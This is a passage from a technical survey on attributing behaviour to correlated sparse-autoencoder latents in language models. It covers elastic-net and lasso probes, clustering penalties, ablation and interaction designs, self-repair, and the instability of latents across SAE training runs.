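Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether such probes improve prediction on 113 yes-or-no tasks, mainly with Gemma-2-9B. They compared them with classifiers on the model's raw activations, including ridge-penalised logistic regression and small neural networks. For each task, they chose the method with the best validation AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one. They then checked whether adding SAE probes to the candidates raised the AUC on test data. With plentiful, balanced data, an SAE probe had the best validation AUC on 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes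 slightly lowered the average test AUC. Nor did adding them meaningfully improve results when examples were scarce, classes were unbalanced or some labels were wrong.

They also generalised worse to altered prompts. In a task to detect the phrase "living room", a single latent had an AUC of 0.99 on English prompts but 0.64 after translation into French, because it did not fire on the French phrase. Removing latents that looked irrelevant raised the AUC by 0.024 and 0.052 on two tasks, much less than altering the prompts had lowered it.

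Interpretable latents did help expose flaws in the data. One latent separated AI-written from human text with an AUC of 0.82. It fired mostly on full stops and other punctuation, and the AI-written texts in that data set ended in a full stop more often than the human texts. Kantamneni and colleagues found that an ordinary probe could reveal the same flaw.

An earlier study had reported a small advantage for SAE probes that pooled activations over all tokens. Kantamneni and colleagues reproduced part of this advantage. Pooling raised the share of tasks on which SAE probes outperformed the competing probes from 2.2% to 19.6%, but the share dropped to 8.7% once the competing probes could also pool information over tokens. These comparisons measure how well the probes predict, and a probe with a slightly lower AUC could still identify the right latents.

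Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, addressed selection more directly, with a method called knockoffs. The method generates an artificial copy of each latent that preserves its correlations with the other latents but adds no information about the label beyond what the real latents carry. It then fits a lasso probe to the real latents and copies together. A latent is selected if its absolute coefficient exceeds that of its copy by a margin chosen to limit the expected share of false discoveries. Enkhbayar selected 129 of the 512 most active latents in a layer of the small model Pythia-70M for classifying the sentiment of film reviews, with a target of at most 10% false discoveries.

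The other 75% may still carry task-relevant signal, although Enkhbayar concludes that they do not. The method tests whether a latent adds information that all the others lack, and neither of two identical latents does. High correlation also weakens the test. Enkhbayar's construction uses one setting for all the copies, and the most redundant combination of latents limits that setting. On standardised latents, a single pair with a correlation of 0.95 would give every copy a correlation of at least 0.9 with its original, and a lasso could then hardly distinguish the two.

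### Equal coefficients and unequal contributions

The clearest recent use of an elastic net on SAE latents is in Mei and Ma's *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). They trained probes to recognise harmful requests, fixed the coefficients, and studied how the latents' contributions changed when they reworded or reformatted a prompt. They call a probe with fixed coefficients a readout.

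Their data were 1,800 prompts, half harmful and half benign, with 1,200 for training and 300 each for validation and testing. They used SAEs with 65,536 latents for Gemma 3 4B and 32,768 for Llama 3.1 8B. After dividing each latent's activations by their root mean square, they minimised

average logistic loss + λ(0.9|w|₁ + 0.05|w|²),

where w holds the coefficients. Validation data led to λ = 0.01 for Gemma and 0.001 for Llama. The fitted probes had 415 and 862 nonzero coefficients and test AUCs of 0.941 and 0.919.

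These probes are close to lasso probes because 90% of the penalty is on absolute values. At a coefficient of 1, the lasso part pulls towards zero nine times as strongly as the squared part, and the two are equal only at a coefficient of 9. In the notation of the grouping theorem, λ₂ is 0.001 for Gemma and 0.0001 for Llama. Mei and Ma scaled the activations without centring them, so the cosine between two columns replaces their correlation in the theorem. At a cosine of 0.95, the theorem allows two coefficients to differ by up to 316 for Gemma and 3,162 for Llama, but the fitting criterion already limits the difference between any two coefficients to about 38 and 150. The squared penalty therefore guaranteed no useful grouping.

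Even perfect grouping would not have made the contributions equal. The probe's score z is a weighted sum, so when a prompt x becomes a variant x′, the score changes by exactly

z(x′) − z(x) = Σ w_f Δ_f,

where Δ_f is the change in the scaled activation of latent f. Each latent contributes its coefficient times its change in activation. If two latents both have a coefficient of 0.5, but one activation rises by 0.8 and the other by 0.04, they contribute 0.40 and 0.02. Latents that were highly correlated on the training prompts may respond differently to a new format, and their contributions then differ even if their coefficients are identical.

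Changes in opposite directions can also cancel when averaged over several variants. The size of a latent's average contribution is |w_f| · A_f · |η_f|, where A_f is the latent's average absolute change. The factor η_f lies between −1 and 1 and is close to zero when the changes mostly cancel.

To find latents with recurring changes, Mei and Ma transformed prompts in six ways, such as adding irrelevant context, wrapping the prompt in a format or changing its punctuation. For each prompt and type of transformation, they used five variants for selection and ten others for evaluation. They took the 400 latents with the largest average absolute changes and kept those that changed in at least four of the five variants, with at least 80% of the changes in the same direction. From these, they selected up to 20 with the largest changes. They did not use the probe's coefficients in this selection.

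They then compared the selected latents with others whose coefficients had the same absolute size, and with the latents that had the largest coefficients. The table gives their results on the ten evaluation variants.

| | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean contribution of latents with recurring changes | 0.240 | 0.370 |
| Mean contribution of latents matched on coefficient size | 0.022 | 0.022 |
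| Mean contribution of latents with the largest coefficients | 0.110 | 0.188 |
| Share of total absolute contribution: up to 20 latents with recurring changes | 43.0% | 56.2% |
| Share of total absolute contribution: 20 latents with the largest contributions on the selection variants | 94.2% | 91.9% |

At equal coefficient size, the latents with recurring changes contributed about 11 times as much as the matched latents in Gemma and 17 times as much in Llama. Much of this difference follows from the identity. Mei and Ma chose latents whose activations changed a lot and compared them with others that had the same coefficients, so the chosen latents were bound to contribute more if their changes recurred on new variants, and the experiment shows that they did. A typical matched latent probably changed little, because only a few dozen of an SAE's latents are active on a given token.

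The result of the comparison with the largest coefficients is less predetermined, and the advantage there was only about twofold. This comparison also counts only latents with nonzero coefficients, which make up fewer than 3% of all latents in either SAE. A researcher who knows the coefficients can do better by computing the contributions directly (last row of the table).

The signs of the contributions matter as well. The overall size of the activation changes was only weakly related to how much closer a prompt came to misclassification. But the signed sum of all contributions on the selection variants had a rank correlation with the actual change on new variants of 0.923 in Gemma and 0.896 in Llama. Ranking prompts only by their distance from the decision threshold before the transformation predicted repeated misclassification with AUCs of 0.863 in Gemma and 0.901 in Llama. Adjusting this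 distance for the selected latents' contributions raised the AUCs to 0.935 and 0.958.

The readout that Mei and Ma describe as a downstream computation is a probe they trained, which the language model does not use. Resetting the selected latents to their original values corrected about 72% of the probe's errors on transformed prompts. They reset the latents only inside the probe, so the experiment does not establish whether the same latents affect the model's answers.

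### A simple cue and a spread-out signal

A sparsity penalty can also favour latents that merely accompany the behaviour. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, make this argument about texts in which a model reasons step by step. Such texts often contain recurring words like "wait", while the reasoning itself can take many forms. Their simplified model of an activation vector is

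h = a·v₁ + b·g,

where v₁ is the direction of the cue word and g is random variation spread evenly over m other directions, with an expected squared length of 1. They assume a dictionary that contains all these directions at right angles to one another, so that any loss comes from the penalty.

With a lasso penalty λ, sparse coding moves each coordinate towards zero by λ/2. The cue is a single coordinate and keeps a − λ/2. The other coordinates have a typical size of only b/√m, and when m is large, nearly all of them fall below the threshold. Ma and colleagues prove that the expected squared length that survives from the spread-out part is at most

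b² · √(2/π) · exp(−u²/2)/u, with u = λ√m/(2b).

For a = b = 1, λ = 0.5 and m = 100, the cue keeps 75% of its length, or 56% of its squared length. The bound for the spread-out part is 1.4%, and the exact value is about 0.24%. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for TopK SAEs.

The theorem is about the SAE's own activations, but a sparse probe trained on the latents can repeat the selection. Suppose 100 uncorrelated latents each have a correlation of 0.1 with the response, so that together they predict it perfectly. At λ₁ = 0.2, the lasso and the elastic net both drop all 100 latents, whereas ridge regression keeps them all. Increasing the elastic net's squared penalty doesn't help, because the grouping effect helps only correlated latents.

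For each combination of model, layer and data set, Ma and colleagues selected the 100 latents whose activations differed most between reasoning texts and ordinary web text, rather than using a penalised probe. They then inserted a few of the words that most activated each latent into the ordinary text. In their main experiments, which covered two Gemma 3 models and a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model, this significantly raised the activation of 45% to 90% of the latents, counting effects as small as 0.2 standard deviations. Between 23% and 66% of the latents showed a large effect of at least 0.8 standard deviations.

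For 248 of the remaining latents, a language model proposed what each one detected and searched for counterexamples, either texts without reasoning that activated the latent or paraphrases of reasoning texts that no longer did. None of the 248 passed as a genuine reasoning feature. This test was demanding, since the model had up to ten rounds to find counterexamples tailored to each latent. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that information about reasoning may be spread over many latents, in which case tests of single latents would miss it.

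Ma and colleagues also amplified three of the top latents in Gemma 3 12B while the model answered difficult questions. Accuracy on a mathematics test was 26.7% without amplification, and 20.0%, 10.0% and 26.7% with it. On a science test, accuracy fell from 37.9% to between 13.6% and 33.3%. They give this experiment little weight because adding a cue word can change a model's performance without engaging a reasoning mechanism.

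### The missing comparison of penalties

No published study appears to have fitted lasso, ridge and elastic-net probes to the same SAE latents and compared the coefficients of correlated ones. Kantamneni and colleagues used a lasso penalty on latents and a ridge penalty on raw activations, so the features and the penalty changed together. Baker (2026), in *ESSI*, used ridge-penalised logistic probes to choose how many latents are needed to represent an object in an image generator. Baker measured how well the selected latents add or remove an object. This does not show how the probe weighted latents that fire together.

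The expected benefit of the squared penalty therefore rests on theory and simple examples. *Elastic Representation (2025)* points out that when the lasso drops one of two almost perfectly correlated features, the dropped feature's information is lost if the correlation later breaks down. It also notes that the elastic net's advantage depends on the quality of the features available for selection.

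Evidence on the stability of feature selection comes from other fields. *A Comparative Study of Feature Selection Methods for EHR Diagnosis Codes (2026)* repeatedly resampled health records and compared the 100 diagnosis codes that each method ranked highest. For the elastic net, the number of codes shared by two lists, divided by the number of distinct codes across both, averaged 0.69, or about 82 shared codes. Another method reached 0.98. Correlated diagnoses are the likely reason for the elastic net's lower figure, according to the study, so a squared penalty does not by itself make a selection stable.

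*Beyond Black Boxes (2025)*, which concerns transformers trained on neural recordings, describes a test for ridge-penalised classifiers on latent units. The test refits the classifier to many resampled data sets and counts how often each coefficient changes sign. This can identify coefficients that are mostly noise, but it cannot separate a relevant latent from an idle near-copy. In the earlier idle-feature example, ridge gave both features positive coefficients, and with enough data both would remain positive in almost every resample.

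## Attributing behaviour to a group of correlated features

A researcher can avoid dividing credit between near-copies by attributing a behaviour to the group as a whole. The researcher first groups correlated features, then intervenes on each group to see whether the behaviour depends on it.

### Clustering before the regression

In *Correlated variables in regression*, Bühlmann, Rütimann and colleagues (2012) proposed clustering the predictors and then selecting whole clusters. They accepted some irrelevant predictors to avoid missing relevant ones.

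One of their clustering methods uses the distance 1 − |ρ|. The other repeatedly merges the two clusters with the highest canonical correlation, which is the largest correlation between any weighted sum of one cluster's columns and any weighted sum of the other's. This can detect dependence that doesn't show up in any single pair of columns. In Zhao and Yu's example, x₃ = ⅔x₁ + ⅔x₂ + ⅓e, both methods can start by merging x₃ with x₁, at a correlation of 0.67. The average correlation of x₂ with these two is only 0.33, so the first method leaves x₂ out at a threshold of 0.5. The canonical correlation is 0.89, so the second method adds it. The second method fails when there are few texts, because two clusters that together have more columns than there are texts will typically have a canonical correlation of 1.

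Bühlmann and colleagues then fit one of two models:

- The cluster representative lasso replaces each cluster with the average of its columns and fits a lasso to the averages.
- The cluster group lasso keeps all the columns and adds the penalty λ Σ w_G |X_G β_G|, where X_G holds the columns of cluster G, β_G their coefficients and w_G a weight for the cluster. It keeps or drops each cluster as a whole.

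Averaging works if the members of a cluster push the response in the same direction, but if they oppose each other, their average can be unrelated to the response. *Efficient Clustering of Correlated Variables and Variable Selection in High-Dimensional Linear Models* (2016) recommends the group lasso when coefficients within a cluster nearly cancel. Its penalty depends on the cluster's contribution to the predictions, X_G β_G, rather than the size of the coefficients, so it shrinks a difference between two features no more than their sum. But the division of that contribution among the features is then as unstable as in least squares, so a researcher should report only the contribution of the whole cluster.

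### Penalties that form groups

Other methods build the grouping into the penalty. The pairwise elastic net, which Lorbert, Eis and colleagues (2010) introduced in *Exploiting Covariate Similarity in Sparse Regression via the Pairwise Elastic Net*, uses a matrix R of similarities between predictors, such as their absolute correlations. It minimises

|y − Xβ|² + η(|β|² + |β|₁² − Σᵢⱼ Rᵢⱼ|βᵢ||βⱼ|).

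If only βᵢ and βⱼ are nonzero, the expression in brackets equals Rᵢⱼ(βᵢ² + βⱼ²) + (1 − Rᵢⱼ)(|βᵢ| + |βⱼ|)². Similar predictors thus get a ridge penalty and dissimilar ones a lasso-like penalty. For two coefficients of the same sign, the grouping theorem of Lorbert and colleagues gives

|βᵢ − βⱼ| ≤ |y| · (|Rᵢ − Rⱼ|/√η + √(2(1 − ρ))/η),

where Rᵢ is column i of R. The two predictors must therefore also have similar similarities to all the others. For two predictors with ρ = 0.95, |y| = 1 and η = 0.5, the bound is 0.732, compared with 0.632 for the naïve elastic net at λ₂ = 0.5. The method also needs a convex penalty, which not every R provides. It fails for three features with similarities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0, for example, and Lorbert and colleagues then mix in more of the ridge penalty.

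The cluster elastic net infers the groups during the fit. Witten, Shojaie and Zhang (2013), in *The Cluster Elastic Net for High-Dimensional Regression With Unknown Variable Grouping*, add to the squared error a lasso penalty δ|β|₁ and the term

(λ/2) Σₖ (1/|Cₖ|) Σ |xⱼβⱼ − xₗβₗ|²,

where the inner sum runs over all pairs j, l in cluster Cₖ. Each squared distance equals (1 − ρ)(βⱼ² + βₗ²) + ρ(βⱼ − βₗ)². For highly correlated features the second part dominates, and it pulls the coefficients towards each other instead of towards zero. The method assumes that features in the same cluster are correlated and make similar contributions xⱼβⱼ to the response. Witten and colleagues prove, for a simplified case with two known clusters, that it distorts differences between clusters no more than ridge does when both shrink differences within clusters equally. With unknown clusters the criterion is not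 convex. Their algorithm alternates between clustering the contributions and refitting the coefficients, and it may stop at a local optimum.

Witten and colleagues simulated 1,000 predictors, including two sets of 50 with correlations of 0.8 within each set. Only half of each set, 50 predictors in total, was relevant. The cluster elastic net had the lowest mean prediction error, at 43.5, compared with 48.7 for the cluster group lasso, 53.4 for the elastic net and 60.4 for the lasso. But it kept an average of 299 predictors, while the elastic net kept 112.

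OSCAR, introduced by Bondell and Reich, can make coefficients exactly equal in size. Its penalty is

λ₁|β|₁ + λ₂ Σ max(|βⱼ|, |βₖ|),

with the sum over all pairs of predictors. SLOPE generalises it by sorting the coefficients by size and giving larger ones larger weights. Figueiredo and Nowak (2014), in *Sparse Estimation with Strongly Correlated Variables using Ordered Weighted L1 Regularization*, proved when equality must occur. Suppose |βᵢ| is larger than |βⱼ|, both coefficients have the same sign, and a small amount ε moves from the first to the second. The OSCAR penalty falls by at least λ₂ε, while the squared error rises by at most about 2ε|y|√(2(1 − ρ)). The fitted coefficients must therefore be equal if

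2|y|√(2(1 − ρ)) < λ₂.

With |y| = 1 and ρ = 0.95, any λ₂ above 0.632 is enough. For SLOPE, the smallest gap between consecutive weights replaces λ₂. Figueiredo and Nowak also prove that the number of observations needed for an accurate fit does not grow with group size. That result assumes that identical columns have true coefficients of equal size, which an attribution would need to establish.

The next table shows the results of these methods on the earlier examples of an idle feature and two opposed features, with a correlation of 0.95 and no noise. Penalties not listed are zero, and the penalty strengths are not matched across methods.

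| Method | Idle feature: y = x₁ | Opposed features: y proportional to x₁ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| True coefficients | 1, 0 | 3.16, −3.16 |
| Naïve elastic net, λ₂ = 0.5 | 0.44, 0.35 | 0.29, −0.29 |
| Pairwise elastic net, η = 0.5 | 0.44, 0.35 | 0.27, −0.27 |
| Cluster elastic net, λ = 1, one cluster | 0.52, 0.47 | 0.15, −0.15 |
| OSCAR, λ₂ = 0.1 | 0.49, 0.49 | 2.66, −2.66 |
| Cluster representative lasso, λ = 0.2 | 0.45, 0.45 | 0, 0 |
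| Cluster group lasso, λ = 0.2, w_G = 1 | 0.90, 0 | 2.85, −2.85 |

In the first example, the cluster elastic net and OSCAR estimate the group's total at 0.99 and 0.97, much better than the elastic net's 0.80. But every method except the group lasso gives the idle feature between 44% and 50% of the total. The group lasso divides the total correctly only because there is no noise, since its coefficients here are the least-squares ones multiplied by 0.9. In the second example, the cluster elastic net would recover the true coefficients if it put the two features in separate clusters. It might well do this in a larger problem, because the features' contributions point in opposite directions.

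### Four ablations for two features

The second step is to ablate the group's members separately and together. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) ablates a set of SAE latents together by subtracting Σ hᵢdᵢ from the activation vector, where hᵢ is the activation of latent i and dᵢ is its atom. It also ablates random sets of the same size as a control.

Suppose two features, u and v, are each either 0 or 1 on a text. In a sample of 400 texts, both are active on 195, neither on 195, only u on 5 and only v on 5, which gives a correlation of 0.95. The table shows four ways an AI system could compute a score from them. Each gives a score of 10 when both are active and 0 when neither is. The regression column gives the naïve elastic net's coefficients on the raw scale, at λ₂ = 0.5 and λ₁ = 0. The next four columns give the score on a text with both features active, after zeroing the features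 named.

| Mechanism | Regression on u, v | None | u | v | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared: 5u + 5v | 3.98, 3.98 | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Redundant: 10 max(u, v) | 3.98, 3.98 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| v idle: 10u | 4.43, 3.53 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Opposed: 20u − 10v | 5.34, 2.62 | 10 | −10 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

The interaction is the drop from ablating both features minus the sum of the drops from ablating each alone. It is positive if ablating either feature causes a larger drop when the other has already been ablated.

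If the two features always fired together, the regression would give both a coefficient of 4.00 under all four mechanisms, because the data would be identical. At a correlation of 0.95, it still gives the opposed feature v a positive coefficient, although v lowers the score by 10. The shared and redundant mechanisms produce the same coefficients even under least squares with any number of texts in these proportions, but the ablations distinguish all four mechanisms.

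The joint ablation is necessary because ablating one redundant feature at a time has no effect, as in the redundant voting that Shilov and colleagues found. When both features are required instead, as in the score 10uv, ablating either one removes the whole score, and the interaction is −10.

*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) cites an experiment on 20 pairs of related SAE features in a biological model. Ablating both features in a pair always had less effect than the sum of the effects of ablating each one alone. The study calls this redundancy, but in the table's terms it is a negative interaction, which fits features that work only together, or whose effects overlap, better than features that can replace each other.

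A positive interaction also has more than one explanation. After an ablation, later components often adjust and preserve part of the behaviour, which researchers call self-repair. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) attributes this to later components that already oppose the ablated one in the intact model and stop opposing it once it is removed. For example, suppose u adds 15 to a score and a later feature v subtracts 5 whenever u is active. The score is 10 in the intact model, 0 without u, 15 without v and 0 without both. The interaction is therefore +5, as if v were a partial backup for u, but the score rises when only v is ablated, which shows that v opposes u.

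*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) applied this arithmetic to the attention heads of GPT-2 small, the components that move information between tokens. The model had to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. The researchers ablated a head by replacing its output with its output on a prompt with different names, then measured the drop in the model's preference for the correct name. One head classed as a backup had an effect of only 0.05 in the intact model, but 0.31 after they ablated the three main heads that copy the name. Three other supposed backup heads showed almost no such change.

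The same arithmetic applies to whole groups. Ablating the 26 heads known to carry out the task lowered the preference by 4.75, and ablating the other 118 lowered it by 1.44. Ablating all 144 lowered it by 3.68, less than ablating the 26 alone. The other 118 heads therefore raise the preference when the 26 are intact and lower it when the 26 are ablated, so they have no single contribution that holds in both conditions.

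### Regression on random ablations

Testing every combination of q features takes 2^q runs, or 1,024 for ten features. Testing random combinations takes far fewer. In each run, the researcher ablates a random subset of the features and measures the behaviour. This produces a new design matrix with one row per run and one column per feature. An entry is 1 if the feature was ablated in that run and 0 otherwise. Each row is called a mask.

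Because the researcher chooses the masks independently of the activations, two features that always fire together can have nearly uncorrelated columns. With 100 masks, the correlation between two columns typically differs from zero by about 0.1. With two predictors, a correlation of 0.95 makes the standard error of each least-squares coefficient 3.2 times as large as it would be with no correlation, while a correlation of 0.1 makes it only 0.5% larger. The regression can then estimate each feature's effect separately, without relying on the grouping effect. With many features and few masks, some pairs of columns will still be more strongly correlated by chance.

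*Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* (2024) fitted such regressions separately for each input, with the model's output as the response. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a lasso to find the attention heads that a model needs for a task. They assumed that only a few heads matter and that the effects of ablating them approximately add up. Some of their masks ablated each head with a fixed probability. Others ensured that every head was ablated about equally often, which gave more stable results.

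Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads. With 100 balanced masks, Bair and colleagues found five heads whose removal lowered accuracy on a test of school mathematics by 40.6 percentage points on average, while accuracy on general tests fell by only 1.0. With 300 masks, the drop in mathematics was 52.4 points. Testing every head separately took 1,024 evaluations, and removing the top five from those tests lowered mathematics accuracy by 47.9 points. But the selected heads varied. With 100 masks, the top five included on average only a third of the top five from the separate tests. Bair and colleagues explain that two heads account for most of the effect, so the order of the rest is mostly noise.

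An additive regression can also miss redundant features. If the four combinations in the earlier table occur equally often, the fitted effects of ablating u and v are:

- −5 and −5 for the shared mechanism
- −5 and −5 for the redundant mechanism
- −10 and 0 if v is idle
- −20 and +10 for the opposed mechanism

To separate the first two, the regression needs another column for runs that ablate both features. The problem is worse when ablations are rare. If each run ablates a feature with a probability of 5%, u's backup is also ablated in only 5% of the runs that ablate u, so the effect assigned to u shrinks from −5 to −0.5.

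*See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) used such a design, with 200 masks that each ablated about 5% of the 1,152 heads. A given pair of heads was therefore ablated together only 0.5 times on average. The study calls its lasso fit a "ranking heuristic" and does not assume that heads act independently.

Other methods estimate the interactions. *SPEX* (2025) uses error-correcting codes to design masks from which a few large interactions can be recovered. Its successor, *ProxySPEX* (2025), found that interactions between heads, particularly within a layer, matter more in the deeper layers of Llama 3.1 8B. Estimating interactions takes many evaluations. When Bair and colleagues compared the methods on mathematics, *ProxySPEX* needed 500 evaluations to search 96 heads, while their additive method needed 300 to search all 1,024 and found heads with a similar effect.

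Either approach would take more computation on an SAE with thousands of latents. A researcher could instead give each cluster one column, ablate clusters at random, and run the four-way test only on members of the clusters that affect the behaviour.

### States the model never meets

Separating features that always occur together puts the model in states that never occur in normal use. If u and v are always equal, ablating only u when both are 1 creates the combination (0, 1), and the result may reflect how the model responds to that abnormal state.

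In the redundant mechanism, the score 10 max(u, v) can also be written as 10u + 10 max(0, v − u). On natural inputs the second term is always zero, so v appears idle. Ablating u activates that term, which restores the full score. The experiment cannot show whether v is a useful backup or the ablation has merely triggered a computation the model never otherwise performs.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, call such computations hidden pathways. They built a small network in which shifting an input from class B towards the average of class A changed the decision to A. For one type of input, the change came entirely from a unit that was inactive on every natural example of either class. When they moved the altered activations back into the range of natural class-A examples, the unit switched off. They also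 proved that copying single coordinates from one natural activation vector to another will eventually produce unnatural vectors unless the natural vectors fill an axis-aligned box, which correlated features do not.

How much this matters depends on the claim. Someone who wants to know what would happen if a developer deleted u needs to observe the altered system, even if its states are unusual. The same result is weaker evidence for a claim about how the intact system normally works. Grant and colleagues likewise hold that a departure from natural activations can be harmless for one claim and harmful for another.

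Attributing behaviour to the group avoids part of the problem. Zeroing u and v together produces (0, 0), which occurs naturally whenever neither feature is active. This lets us measure the group's total effect without separating the two features, although the rest of the network may still be in an unusual state. For example, if the text is about dogs, other features will still indicate dogs after both dog latents are zeroed. The objection applies more strongly to random masks that ablate dozens of heads at once.

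Naturally occurring texts can help show how much each feature in a group contributes to the behaviour. In the sample of 400 texts above, ten have only one of the two features active. On these texts, the redundant mechanism gives scores of 10 and 10, the idle case gives 10 and 0, and the opposed case gives 20 and −10. A researcher can search a larger corpus for more such texts, but texts with only one active feature may also differ from the others in other ways that affect the score.

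Interventions can also be designed to keep activations closer to natural ones. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists replacing a component's output with its value on another, randomly chosen input, as an alternative to using zero or the average. Each value is then natural, but the combination may not be. Grant and colleagues trained interventions with an added penalty for straying from natural activations. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, the penalty made the altered activations more natural without making the interventions less accurate, but they note that it does not rule out hidden pathways.

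Staying close to natural activations can also hide relevant components. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues only swapped the two names in the prompt, the interaction between each head and the rest of the model nearly vanished. But four heads that help detect the repeated name dropped out of the top 26, including one that had ranked second with the less similar prompts. The swap leaves their part of the computation largely unchanged because the prompt still contains a repeated name.

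## Why the guarantee needs a fixed design matrix

The grouping theorem applies to language model activations as it does to gene measurements, as long as the design matrix stays the same during the fit. A researcher can meet this condition by freezing the model and the SAE and using a fixed set of prompts. The theorem then holds for a probe fitted to the recorded activations, even though a neural network produced them.

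When the columns are SAE latents, however, they no longer have a stable meaning. A gene is the same gene in every laboratory, and neuron 512 of a given layer is the same neuron for everyone who downloads the model, but an SAE latent belongs to one training run, with its own dictionary size, penalty and random seed. The theorem can therefore hold for two columns that another training run would not have produced. The design matrix also depends on the choice of prompts, whether its columns are neurons or latents.

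### Splitting

A wider SAE often replaces one latent with several narrower ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) cites a latent for base64, a way of writing data as text. In a larger SAE, it split into three latents, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text.

The easiest case to compute is a latent that splits into k identical copies. Let each copy's correlation with the response be 0.8, and let λ₁ = 0.2 and λ₂ = 0.5. All copies get the same coefficient β, so the stationarity condition for each is (k + λ₂)β = 0.8 − λ₁/2, which gives β = 0.7/(k + 0.5). A second feature, uncorrelated with the copies, has a correlation of 0.5 with the response, so its coefficient is 0.4/1.5 = 0.267 for every k.

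| Copies | Coefficient of each copy | Total for the copies | Coefficient of the second feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.467 | 0.467 | 0.267 |
| 2 | 0.280 | 0.560 | 0.267 |
| 3 | 0.200 | 0.600 | 0.267 |
| 4 | 0.156 | 0.622 | 0.267 |

With three or more copies, the second feature ranks first, although the language model has not changed. The sum of the copies' coefficients also rises, because k equal coefficients that sum to t have squares that sum to t²/k, so the squared penalty on the group weakens as k grows. With a lasso penalty alone, the sum would be 0.7 for any number of copies.

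In practice, a latent usually splits into parts instead of copies. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six latents, one for each colour and shape. A large one might learn nine, one for each combination, because a blue square then needs only one active latent instead of two. If all combinations are equally common, the latents for blue circles, blue squares and blue triangles have pairwise correlations of −0.125, and each has a correlation of 0.5 with the original blue latent.

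The grouping theorem gives no useful bound at such correlations, but the ranking still reverses. Suppose the latent for blue again has a correlation of 0.8 with the response, and shape is irrelevant. Each of the three narrower latents then has a correlation of 0.4 with the response and a coefficient of 0.3/1.25 = 0.24, below the second feature's 0.267. Standardisation accounts for much of the drop, since the coefficient per unit of raw activation is only 23% lower than the original latent's.

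Adding up the group's contributions to the prediction helps, but the total still depends on the SAE. The group's fitted contribution has length 0.467 for the single latent, 0.36 for the three parts and 0.622 for the four copies. All three are larger than the second feature's 0.267.

Leask and colleagues compared eight SAEs, with 768 to 98,304 latents, for one layer of GPT-2 Small. They added latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. Latents whose atoms had a cosine below 0.7 with every atom of the smaller SAE tended to reduce the error, so the smaller SAE had missed some information. The others tended to increase it, because they duplicated information the smaller SAE already had. Leask and colleagues call the choice of dictionary size subjective and recommend trying several. For a probe, this means checking whether a ranking holds at more than one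 dictionary size.

A split does not necessarily reveal finer structure in the model, because the training objective can favour splitting even when there is no finer structure to find. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an analysis by Makelov and colleagues of data with exactly two underlying features. A randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower combined reconstruction error and sparsity penalty than the best dictionary of two latents, for penalty weights up to about 7.

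Splitting can also lower scores that do not come from a regression. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) tested latents one at a time for specialised roles in attention. In one test, 9.75% of the latents for Llama-3.1-8B passed, compared with 53.82% for a Gemma-2 model. One proposed explanation is that the larger SAE for Llama splits features, so each part produces only a weaker version of the original feature's effect. This remains a hypothesis because the models and SAEs also differed in other ways.

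### Basis

Two sets of columns can contain the same information and still give different attributions. In the earlier idle-feature example, x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of 0.95 and the response is y = x₁. We can replace the two columns with their sum and difference, each rescaled to length 1. The new columns are uncorrelated, because (x₁ + x₂)ᵀ(x₁ − x₂) = 1 − 1 = 0, and we can recover the old columns from them.

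With λ₂ = 0.5 and λ₁ = 0, the naïve elastic net now gives the sum a coefficient of 0.658 and the difference a coefficient of 0.105. In terms of the original features, the fitted model is 0.667x₁ + 0x₂. The idle feature, x₂, now gets no credit, whereas the same penalty on the original columns gave it 44% of the total. The new fit is the least-squares fit shrunk by a third, so with noisy data it would divide the credit as unstably as least squares does.

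An SAE's activations cannot be negative, so it cannot represent every difference between features, but nested concepts provide a realistic case. Suppose 200 of 400 texts mention a dog, and in 190 of these the dog is a golden retriever. One SAE has a latent for dogs and a latent for golden retrievers, with a correlation of 0.95. Another has a latent for golden retrievers and a latent for other dogs, with a correlation of −0.15. If the response is 1 whenever a text mentions a dog, the same penalties give these coefficients:

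| SAE | Golden retrievers | Second latent |
|---|---|---|
| Golden retrievers and all dogs | 0.354 | 0.442 |
| Golden retrievers and other dogs | 0.652 | 0.173 |

The column for golden retrievers is identical in both design matrices, but its coefficient nearly doubles. A statement such as "the golden retriever latent contributes 0.35" is therefore incomplete without a list of the other latents.

SAEs can differ because of the random seed alone. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with about 131,000 latents on a feed-forward network in Llama 3 8B and found that SAEs with different seeds shared only 30% of their features. Leask and colleagues found much higher agreement between two SAEs with 3,072 latents, where 94% of the atoms in one had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with some atom in the other.

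Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured reproducibility for each latent separately. They trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 latents each on the same GPT-2 layer and counted how often an atom from one run had a match in the others, again with a cosine of at least 0.7. On average, an atom had a match in about 75% of the other runs. Many atoms recurred in nearly every run, and a smaller group in almost none.

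Together, the atoms that did not recur occupied a region of activation space that the unstable atoms of other runs also occupied. Gerasimov and colleagues infer that the runs often choose different bases for the same region, which they call basis ambiguity. But the region is large, with an effective dimension of 59–65% of the whole space, compared with about 80% for the stable atoms.

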